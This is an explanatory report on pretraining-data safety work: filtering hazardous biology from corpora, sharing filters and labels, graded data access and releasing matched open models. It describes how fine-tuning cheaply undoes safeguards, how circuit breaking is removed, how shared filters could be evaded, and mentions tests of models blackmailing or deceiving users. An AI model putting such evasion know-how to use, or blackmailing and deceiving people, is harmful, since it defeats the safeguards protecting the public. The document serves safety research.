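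Difficulty assigning credit is probably another obstacle, though this is a guess about how large companies work. The downsides of changing the corpus appear early, in the base model's test scores, while the benefits appear months later, after other people have post-trained the model. If the finished assistant behaves well, the post-training team can reasonably take the credit, and without a matched model nobody can show how much of it belongs to the corpus. A manager who must justify a budget may prefer work with a quicker and more visible effect.

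### Secret data mixtures

A data mixture is the set of sources in a corpus and the share that each contributes. Many developers treat theirs as a trade secret, which makes publishing an experiment less attractive to them and less useful to others. A lab has to reveal part of its mixture to describe the experiment well enough for others to repeat it. Without a detailed description, other labs can't compare that mixture with their own, so they don't know whether the result would hold for them. A lab may compromise by publishing the result without the recipe. Geodesic Research complains that Anthropic did this.

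*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 points of information. Five of these concern the training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether the description is enough to rebuild it. The average score on these five was 15 percent, and eight companies scored zero, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

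Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as one reason companies disclose little about how they train their models. Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a company facing a similar claim has little reason to list its data sources. Companies may also keep quiet about their computing infrastructure because they regard it as a competitive advantage. But IBM earned every point for data, compute and training methods, so companies can be open despite these pressures. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is largely a choice. IBM sells mainly to businesses and is not racing to build the most capable model, so it probably had less to lose from disclosure.

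The average score over all 100 points fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, since 55 of its questions were new and some of the others had become stricter. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on.

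Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for these summaries and describes it as a "common minimal baseline". Compliance was slow. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries as of 12 January 2026, which they assessed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Enforcement began in August 2026. AIAL, an Irish research group, now lists 80 summaries in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, along with 46 models that by its preliminary count should have one but apparently do not.

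The larger number of summaries has brought only a little more detail. AIAL grades each one from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the low grades. Most providers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows over time, but don't say which version they used. None lists the websites it crawled itself, although the form asks for them. Microsoft writes that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether it did. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* also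 points out that the form asks for corpus size in bands so wide that very different models often fall into the same one.

AIAL judges the summaries largely by whether people can use them to defend their rights, for example over copyright. A researcher who wants to reproduce a lab's baseline needs even more detail, including each source's share, the exact filters and the order of the text. Such summaries also do little to help outsiders find out whether a company trained a matched model to test a change.

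### What labs are known to spend

Showing that labs spend too little would require comparing what they spend on pretraining experiments for safety with what those experiments are worth to everyone. Companies reveal little about what they spend. In the transparency index, Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine points about compute, including how a company divides its compute among its teams. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the total cost of a model.

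IBM estimated that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for trial runs to choose the training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. The company Writer put its own model's cost at $7 to 8 million, of which about $1.5 million was for research and development. Experiments were a substantial part of both budgets, and IBM's trial runs cost as much as its final pretraining run. Neither breakdown separates safety from other work, and both companies do far less AI work than the frontier labs.

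Staff numbers are a rough substitute for spending figures. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from about 2023, counts about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of about 400 employees at the company. The figure is old, covers a single team and leaves out compute. The essay also says that OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers but that few good ones were available. A shortage of researchers would keep spending low even at a company with perfect incentives.

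Geodesic Research relies on a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and on computing time from the UK AI Security Institute. It chooses simple methods that it can hand over to frontier labs, and has advisers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Donors and taxpayers are therefore paying for research whose main users are some of the world's richest companies, perhaps because those companies would not have paid for it. The arrangement may also be a sensible division of labour, since Geodesic says it stayed independent so that it could publish all the details of its work.

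The claim that labs underinvest in pretraining experiments is therefore an inference from incentives, and the evidence above does not measure the shortfall. Secrecy fits the theory, but the public record would look much the same if labs had run dozens of these experiments and kept the results private. To test the claim directly, someone all the labs trust could ask each of them in confidence which experiments it had rejected because of cost, and how much it would have paid for each result. If the labs' combined amounts for a rejected experiment exceeded its cost, they would have missed a worthwhile joint project. However, a lab that expected a bill would have a reason to understate its amount.

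### The case that labs already spend enough

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each paid for late-addition experiments and published results, including a disappointing one from OpenAI. Geodesic Research says that frontier labs now use such techniques in production. The three companies have shared more than a strict reading of the model would predict, but none of them reported matched models trained from scratch on different text, the expensive kind of experiment that the public-good argument is mainly about.

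A lab also gains privately from a better-behaved model. Askell and colleagues explain that customers pay more for products they believe are safe, and that a company with unsafe products can expect lawsuits, a damaged reputation and stricter regulation. If markets worked well and everybody knew the risks, companies would spend the right amount on safety without any help. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI meets these conditions, mainly because customers can't judge the safety of a neural network and much of the harm would fall on other people.

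The strength of a lab's private incentive probably depends on the behaviour. Customers notice a coding assistant that deletes their files, so a lab has a strong reason to prevent that, but they may never notice one that deceives them skilfully. Filtering out knowledge of dangerous viruses mostly protects people who are not customers, and it may slightly annoy customers who are biologists. This suggests that labs will spend about enough on preventing visible faults and too little on preventing hidden deception and misuse.

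Low spending may also be a reasonable response to weak results such as OpenAI's, where scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on, whichever documents the model had been trained on. A lab that believed this result would sensibly spend its next million dollars on reinforcement learning. The same choice could be right for the whole field. If the experiment had only a 40 percent chance of producing something useful, the expected joint gain of the five labs that each gain 4 would fall from 20 to 8, below the cost of 10. Even labs that coordinated perfectly should then not run it, unless the public's gain made up the difference.

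But OpenAI tested only one collection of documents, added late in training, so its result is weak evidence about changes made throughout pretraining. Mixed results can also be a reason to spend more, because an experiment is most useful when its outcome could change what a developer does. A developer who already knows whether a method works learns little from another test.

Another objection is that some of this research may do harm by speeding up AI development. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that practical alignment work has repeatedly had this effect. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers developed and which became a central part of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from a 175-billion-parameter model that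 had only supervised fine-tuning. The essay also describes WebGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor, which gave a model internet access partly in the hope of making it more honest. Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback, has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations. The essay disputes this, but leaves open whether faster progress has been bad for the world overall.

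Research on pretraining data could have the same effect, because a lab that learns how documents shape an assistant's character can use that knowledge to build a more attractive product. The evidence for this is weak so far, since alignment pretraining slightly lowered scores on tests of general ability. If the objection is right, the field's gain from some experiments is smaller than the sum of the labs' gains, and may be negative. Labs would also tend to have the strongest commercial reasons to run these experiments without outside money. A donor who takes the objection seriously could still fund tests of filters that remove dangerous knowledge, because these filters do little to make a model more capable and few customers would pay extra for them.

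## Building a filtered corpus that several labs can use

Filters for dangerous knowledge are good candidates for shared work because most developers would want to delete roughly the same text, and a lab loses little by helping a rival delete it. The team first chooses a target and labels examples. It then uses a keyword search and a classifier to find the text to delete, replaces that text, checks for errors and publishes the result with documentation. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, describes one version of this process in unusual detail. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), reports a similar study at Anthropic, with a smaller effect and fewer details.

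### Choosing a target and labelling examples

O'Brien and colleagues aimed their filter at the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover only fairly harmless background knowledge, so the team could be open about its data and results. A lab that filtered out truly hazardous text could not publish examples of it.

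WMDP comes with 24,453 papers that contain the unwanted knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. Almost all of these are scientific papers, but a web corpus also contains news, lecture notes and exam questions. So O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and a larger model judge about 75,000 web documents. Their classifier's training set contained 198,184 documents.

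Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they generated some to test their classifiers. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests answered WMDP questions to produce harmful examples, and the ordinary version answered school and university science questions to produce harmless ones. This costs very little, but the documents resemble exam answers, unlike most web pages.

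### A keyword search and then a classifier

The corpus for *Deep Ignorance* held 410 million web documents for pretraining and 89 million for midtraining. To search it with little compute, O'Brien and colleagues used an open language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the labelled papers. They kept only the terms that the model classified as relevant to biological risk and that appeared in the unwanted papers at least 40 percent of the time. This left 6,178 terms, and the search flags any document that contains two or more of them. In a test, it caught 98 percent of the unwanted papers, but 42 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless. When the test included ordinary web pages, the harmless share rose to 56 percent.

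The search cleared about 92 percent of the pretraining documents. A small classifier can then score the rest. Long documents are split into pieces, and the whole document is rejected if any piece scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred deleting harmless text to missing hazardous text. In midtraining, the search alone removed 9.36 percent of documents, and the search followed by the classifier removed 4.96 percent. With the threshold at 0.5, both filters together removed 2.02 percent of midtraining documents and 0.94 percent of pretraining documents.

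Building and running this pipeline took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which O'Brien and colleagues report as 0.83 percent of the compute for training one model. About two thirds was used to have large language models write and label examples, 2 percent to train the classifier, and 30 percent to run it. Filtering took a much larger share of chip time, occupying 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 H100-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training a model. Small classifiers probably use H100s inefficiently, and the keyword search runs on ordinary processors.

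At $2.74 an hour, 2,880 hours of compute cost only about $7,900, so saving compute is a weak reason to share a filter. Producing good labels and testing whether the filter works cost much more. Making WMDP's questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* used a compute contract worth $476,000.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding harmful documents, from matching names on a list to having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each text against written rules. They scored most of them by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

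### Replacing the deleted text

Deleting documents changes the balance of a corpus as well as its length. A filter for hazardous biology also removes a lot of ordinary biology, so a model might do worse on WMDP because it was trained on less science. To limit this, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps in midtraining with documents that the keyword search had flagged and the classifier had cleared. Tice and colleagues repeated random documents, which keeps the length of the corpus but not the share of each subject. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of text, so both of their models were trained on the same number of documents. This avoids repetition, but only a developer with text to spare can do it.

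For several labs to compare results on a shared corpus, its publisher needs to supply the text that replaces what the filter removed and set the order of the documents. Otherwise each lab will fill the gaps differently, and the differences between their models won't come from the filter alone.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, and three language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. They dropped those 405 from the multiple-choice test. They also ran a version in which they never show the model the options together and instead check which answer it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both. The last column is an average over four tests of general ability.

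| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

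All four filtered models fell to about chance when the answer options were hidden, and lost between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Their scores on each test were within 3 points of each other, so the drop from the unfiltered model is probably real even though nobody repeated the runs with new seeds.

The table is less useful for choosing between the filters. Almost all of the third row's apparent gain in general ability, nearly 2 points, comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The score on that test rose from 47 to 54 percent, and there is no obvious reason why deleting virology should help. If an unrelated score can move by 7 points between runs, a difference of 1 or 2 points between filters means very little.

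Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without the filter. On WMDP questions, filtering lowered the score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, a drop of about a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, science, code and prose showed no significant loss, and the results for mathematics were noisy. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes the two studies' results as similar. The effect was in the same direction in both, with little loss of other abilities, which is useful evidence because the two teams used different corpora and classifiers. The size of the effect is harder to compare, since Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing.

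The more distinctive result of *Deep Ignorance* is that filtering held up well against deliberate attempts to undo it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but stayed below the unfiltered model's original score. Earlier tests of safeguards on models with more than a billion parameters had stopped at 3,000 steps or fewer, and most safeguards failed much sooner.

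Training for 10,000 steps would cost an attacker only about $30, since by the usual rule, training 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 11 H100-hours. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands, but argue that good training data is harder to get. Their results partly support this. When they fine-tuned models on the 80,000 deleted midtraining documents that their classifier rated most hazardous, the models recovered less than from the same number of tokens of WMDP papers. Filtering also doesn't address other weaknesses of open models, such as their ability to use dangerous information they read in a search result.

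### Finding the errors

Hazardous documents are rare, so a filter with a low error rate can still delete mostly harmless text. If a fraction p of the corpus is hazardous, and the filter catches a fraction r of the hazardous text and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of deletions that are correct is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that 0.1 percent of a 500-billion-token corpus is hazardous, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of it with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The classifier deletes 475 million hazardous tokens and about 5 billion harmless ones, so less than one-eleventh of the deleted text is hazardous. At the average document length in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus, the harmless tokens amount to about 4 million documents. Now suppose that a slower classifier checks everything the first one flagged, again catching 95 percent of the hazardous text but wrongly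 confirming 10 percent of the harmless text.

| Millions of tokens | One classifier | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text deleted | 475 | 451 |
| Harmless text deleted | 4,995 | 500 |
| Hazardous text left in | 25 | 49 |
| Share of deletions that are correct | 8.7% | 47% |

The second check saves 4.5 billion tokens of harmless text but lets nearly twice as much hazardous text through.

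Wrongly removing 1 percent of a corpus does little harm if the loss is spread evenly, but filters make most of their mistakes on text similar to what they are meant to remove. If biology and medicine make up 3 percent of a 500-billion-token corpus, or 15 billion tokens, and four fifths of the mistakes fall there, the filter deletes more than a quarter of all biology and medicine. A model trained on what remains might have nearly the same average scores but be much less useful to a doctor. On a frontier corpus of 30 trillion tokens, the same 1 percent is 300 billion tokens, more than half of the entire smaller corpus.

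O'Brien and colleagues checked random samples of what they had deleted. Many of the scientific papers were plausible targets. Other deletions were plainly mistakes, such as a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They conclude that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

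Checking deletions is fairly easy. In the example, a team that reviews 400 random deleted documents can estimate the share of correct deletions with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Finding what the filter missed is much harder, because only about one part in 20,000 of the remaining text is hazardous, and a random sample of 400 documents would almost certainly contain none. A team can instead review documents that scored just below the threshold, or plant known hazardous documents in the corpus and count how many the filter catches. Training a model on the filtered corpus and testing it for hazardous knowledge is the most convincing check, but by far the most expensive.

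Chen and colleagues found that a classifier can score well on a test and still filter real documents poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules had the best F1 score, so they used it to confirm what the smaller classifier flagged. The model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on the WMDP questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones in the test. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a similar problem with a classifier for conversations, which flagged harmless discussions of current events. It explains that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic examples don't capture well.

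The documentation for a shared corpus should report the filter's error rates on real documents separately for each kind of source, because a lab can't tell from a single overall accuracy figure whether the filter will suit its own data. The documentation should also give the definition of the target, the origin of the labels, the threshold, the share deleted from each source, the replacement method and the date of the newest text.

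### What researchers have released

The public collection for *Deep Ignorance* contains the two unfiltered corpora, the revised WMDP tests and models trained with each filter setting, but it lists no filtered corpus or trained classifier. O'Brien and colleagues write that they withheld their filtered data out of caution. Because the unfiltered corpora are public, anyone with a filtered version could compare the two and identify the deleted documents.

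Tice and colleagues could release more, because text about AI is not hazardous in the same way. They released their pretraining and midtraining corpora after removing the 9.3 and 7.9 percent of the data, respectively, that their keyword lists flagged. They also released their models, their test questions and their 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, which saves the next group about $55,000.

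OpenAI has already used part of this collection for its midtraining study. Sharing it reduced OpenAI's costs and produced a result that neither OpenAI nor the group that built the collection would have obtained alone. Training on the collection could invalidate the matching test questions, so a distinctive string in every document would help later developers keep it out of their corpora.

Maini and colleagues also built a corpus for safety, SafeWeb, by rewriting web pages. Chen and colleagues published their method and results, but another lab would have to build its own classifier to use them.

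### Corpus, classifier, labels or exclusion list

Instead of sharing a whole corpus, labs could share the trained classifier, the labelled examples used to train it, or a list of specific documents to delete.

| What labs share | Cost saved | Fit with private data | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered corpus | Nearly all the preparation, and a baseline run if someone releases the model too | Poor | Low, unless the unfiltered version is public |
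| Classifier | Labelling and training, about 70 percent of the filtering compute | Good | Moderate, because it can rank public documents by hazard |
| Labels | The experts' time, often the largest cost | Very good | High |
| Exclusion list | One search of the public web | Poor | Moderate to high |

A common corpus is best for research because labs that train on the same documents in the same order can compare results directly and use one unfiltered model as a shared control. But a frontier developer won't give up its own licensed books, code and crawled pages for a public corpus of 500 billion tokens. It would learn from experiments on the common corpus but still have to filter its own data.

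A classifier suits that second job because a lab can run it privately without revealing anything about its data. The lab still has to check the error rate on its own sources, particularly if they include languages or formats missing from the classifier's training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on English text, and suspect that this is why it wrongly deleted translation exercises. Anyone who has the classifier can also misuse it by running it on a public crawl and reading the highest-scoring documents.

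Labels are more adaptable, because each lab can use them to train a classifier that suits its own data and budget, but they are also the most dangerous thing to share.

An exclusion list is simple to apply, but it covers only documents that the labs have in common, and it misses copies with a different address or slightly different wording. Replacing each entry with a hash, a short code computed from the document, hides little from anyone with the same public crawl, because they can hash every document and look for matches. A trusted organisation could compute the hashes with a secret key, but each lab would then have to send it their documents or run software that protects the key.

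It probably makes sense for most labs to run experiments on a public corpus and filter their own data with a classifier shared only with vetted developers. The labels could stay with whoever made them.

### Ways that sharing can fail

The attacker's $30 fine-tuning run shows why labelled data needs protection. O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting a good set of hazardous documents could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, which is much of the reason filtering is hard to undo. A leaked set of labels would spare an attacker that work and expense. WMDP reduces this risk by using harmless stand-ins, but a classifier trained on them may miss the documents that matter most. Makers of a shared filter have to choose between labels that are safe to share and labels that match the real danger, and no published study measures how much accuracy a filter loses with the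 safer labels.

Shared corpora also become dated. A keyword list from 2019 would have had no term for Covid-19, and a list of AI companies and products goes out of date within months. This matters less in an experiment than in a product, because every arm of the experiment uses the same old text. But if researchers keep using a corpus for years because earlier results depend on it, their findings will apply to a version of the web that current models no longer learn from. Releasing new versions regularly would help, as long as somebody reruns the baseline for each one.

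Licences are another obstacle. The compiler of a web corpus can license the selection and the annotations, but not the copyright in other people's pages. If an owner has pages withdrawn, nobody can repeat the earlier runs exactly. Synthetic text can be restricted too, because commercial providers often limit the use of their models' output to develop competing models. Tice and colleagues generated some of their synthetic text with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If a release records which model wrote each document, a cautious lab can leave out the output of particular models.

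The failure most specific to sharing a corpus is that one filtering mistake reaches every lab. Separate filters offer less protection than one would expect, though, because an attacker can choose whichever model has the most hazardous knowledge. Suppose five labs each use a filter that misses 5 percent of hazardous documents. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab trains on a given hazardous document is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If the labs share one filter, the chance is 5 percent.

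Other kinds of error do less harm if labs use separate filters. If a shared filter wrongly deletes most text about a tropical disease, every lab's model will answer questions about it poorly, and doctors will have no better model to use. A filter can also fail completely, as Anthropic's two-step version did, and if it were shared, every lab would lose its protection at once. Someone who knows exactly how the shared filter works could also write documents that get past it at every lab. Separate filters also help labs find errors, because they can check the documents that the filters classify differently. Labs could keep most of the benefit of sharing if they all used one classifier and each also ran a different one on a small sample.

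### Proposals for graded access

The most detailed scheme for sharing hazardous data covers biological datasets, such as gene sequences, rather than ordinary text. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Levels 2 and 3 add measurements of how viruses behave, in families that could cause animal pandemics or infect people. Level 4 covers variants that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics. About 1 percent of biological data would be restricted, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the Cognitive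 Revolution podcast with one of the proposal's authors.

The controls grow stricter with each level and include identity checks, download limits, access logs and decoy records that reveal a theft when opened. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved researchers run their code on the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for large AI training runs.

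A similar environment could hold labelled hazardous text. Labs would train classifiers inside it and export the classifiers but not the labels. The proposal as written would prevent this, because it bars researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on high-hazard content. A small classifier that only outputs a score seems much less dangerous than a model that can generate text, so an exception could be reasonable if tests showed that nobody could extract the training documents from the classifier.

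The case for controlling the data itself rests on experience with biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal later fine-tuned it on the missing sequences, and it became better at predicting human viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the Covid-19 virus escape immunity. Excluding data therefore protects an open model only while the data is hard to obtain. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, makes the same point in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), and adds that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky and have to guess.

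Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels are partly guesswork too. They assume that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important for dangerous abilities, but some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, restricting only the higher levels would achieve little. They also focus on newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. This makes the scheme less useful for text corpora, since many of the documents a filter removes are published papers.

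*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) is a post by a researcher at the University of Virginia about how the scheme would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone would first have to recognise the outbreak and decide to lift them, and the early weeks matter most.

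Related proposals would control access to biological data or tools. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes that governments and research funders adopt narrow restrictions on pathogen data and review them regularly. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes graded access to the tools rather than the data, with identity checks on users. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, wants managed access partly to help researchers combine American biological data, which is scattered across incompatible systems. None of these proposals has yet become a working system for AI training data. According to BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls*, nobody is doing the experiments that would show whether such controls gain useful time, or building the institutions to run them.

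O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more modest form of graded access, which a single company could try with a model it keeps on its own servers. The company would filter dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and put it in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would still get full answers, and the company could correct a filtering mistake by adding the missing documents to the database, without retraining the model.

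## Releasing matched open models for others to study

A group that downloads a shared corpus still has to pretrain a model before it can learn what the filter did. If the trained models are shared too, many questions can be studied without that step. Companies often release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But they usually release one finished assistant, and an outsider studying a data intervention needs matched models to compare.

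### What a useful release contains

The most important part of a release is a matched pair of models, trained with and without the intervention, in both base and post-trained versions. Outsiders can then run tests that the original team didn't think of, or fine-tune both models in the same way and see whether the gap between them lasts. They can also study the models' internal activity. Model diffing compares this activity in two models to find differences between them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from the activity, such as whether the model is processing a harmful request. Activation steering adds a chosen pattern to the activity to see how the model's behaviour changes. Tice and colleagues suggest all three as uses for their models.

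Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, let researchers see when an effect appeared and resume training from an earlier point with different text. Continuing exactly as the original run would have requires the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser state, a record of recent updates that influences the next ones. Without these, restarting changes the model a little, so the control run has to be restarted in the same way. Checkpoints are cheap to store, since a hundred copies of a model with 6.9 billion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at the usual precision.

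Researchers who have the training text in its original order can check whether it contained a test question and look for the documents behind a behaviour. They can also repeat some of it during later training, which helps a model keep what it has learned. O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, is surprised by how often safety researchers skip this step and then struggle with incoherent models. The training code and exact test prompts matter because small variations in either can produce a difference in results that looks like an effect of the data. The licence has to let people modify the models and publish the results of attacks on them.

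The table shows what these parts allow, with costs for a model of 6.9 billion parameters at the prices used earlier.

| What an outsider does | What the release must include | Approximate cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Run new tests | Matched weights | $150 |
| Try to undo a safeguard with 300 million tokens of fine-tuning | Matched weights | $30 |
| Add 1 billion tokens of documents after midtraining | Base models and some midtraining text | $100 |
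| Repeat fine-tuning and preference training | Base models, post-training data and code | $550 |
| Repeat midtraining with different text | Checkpoints from the end of pretraining, midtraining text and code | $5,000 |
| Pretrain another arm | Whole corpus in order, and code | $50,000 |

Everything above the last row is within reach of a university group. The release of weights alone covers only the first two rows.

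### SafeLM and SafeWeb

*Safety Pretraining*, by Maini and colleagues, combines more kinds of data intervention than the other releases. Its SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters and use the training settings and data sources of SmolLM2, a family of small open models.

Maini and colleagues first scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They used a small classifier, trained on 10,000 examples labelled by a version of GPT-4, and a 7-billion-parameter language model, and kept the higher of the two scores for each page. This catches more harmful text than either method alone, but also flags more harmless text.

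An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the pages with scores of 1 to 3, using 12 prompts for formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. Every sentence had to be safe to read on its own. The result is SafeWeb, a corpus of more than 100 billion tokens. Maini and colleagues turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. To vary the conversations, they often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations. They then turned the refusals into articles on the same moral lessons.

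To label harmful passages, the researchers inserted a warning marker at random places, amounting to 5 percent of the passage's length. They put no markers in safe passages. Rates of 3 and 10 percent worked less well. When the finished model writes, a search procedure keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. It discards the half where the marker is most likely and chooses the most probable of the rest.

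Maini and colleagues tested each step after giving the models ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning them on school mathematics problems. From the third row on, each row below adds to the one before it.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks (percent) |
|---|---|
| Unselected web text | 38.8 |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6 |
| Refusals added | 25.1 |
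| Moral education added | 20.0 |
| Warning markers added | About 8 |

Maini and colleagues attribute the increase in the second row to the model never seeing harmful text and so not learning how to respond to it. That is plausible, but a 5-point rise between two models could also be partly chance. Refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education by 5.1, although the paper describes moral education as bringing the largest gain. Moral education did bring the rate to its lowest point before the markers, and the articles might have helped more if they had come first.

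Using the markers in pretraining worked much better than using them only in fine-tuning, which left a rate of about 30 percent. The search procedure is not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can generate text without it. The 8 percent figure may therefore be too optimistic for an open model, and 20 percent may be closer to the rate with a determined user.

The experiment also shows why a release should include base models and let people fine-tune them. Attacks succeeded 44 percent of the time against the standard base model and 11 percent of the time against the safety-pretrained one. After safety training, both models seemed to resist nearly all attacks. An outsider who could test only those versions would have concluded that the pretraining data made little difference. The gap returned when the models were fine-tuned on the mathematics problems.

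Maini and colleagues released SafeLM, the three synthetic datasets, their classifier and a set of attacks written for base models. Generating SafeWeb alone would cost about $500,000 at the batch price used earlier for commercial synthetic text. But generating it with the open Llama model takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 7 percent of the compute for one training run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so the release saves another group much less than that price suggests.

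### Two suites with 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues invite others to attack the models in the Deep Ignorance suite, compare filtering with methods that remove knowledge after training, and study what the filter changed inside the network.

One of their own experiments shows what a matched pair can reveal without further training. They had Claude write questions based on the abstracts of papers about biological risk. The filtered model did little better than guessing when it saw only the question, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt also contained the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to break down when it starts to process a dangerous subject, worked better in this test. However, this is the safeguard that fine-tuning quickly undid, so an attacker could remove it and then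 put the papers in the prompt.

Tice and colleagues released a larger family of models, which includes their four main arms, the versions with documents added late, and a version with both filtering and aligned documents. They provide a diagram showing which model each one descends from, so other researchers can find the right control. Researchers can also use the suite to look for effects outside the original questions. For example, in a personality test with 8,000 items, the base models differed little on the five traits psychologists usually measure, which suggests that the documents about AI had a fairly narrow effect.

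The models in both suites often perform about as well as Llama 2, an open model from 2023. Researchers can use them to study how text shapes a model's expectations, but not to test whether a data intervention prevents skilled sabotage.

### What reuse saves

Tice and colleagues started their unfiltered arm from the Deep Ignorance checkpoint, which let them skip that arm's pretraining stage, 500 of the 550 billion tokens in a run. This reduced the total for the four arms from about 80,000 H100-hours to 62,000, saving about $50,000 at $2.74 an hour. The four unfiltered models with documents added late also started from this checkpoint, so five finished models came from one pretraining run that another project had paid for.

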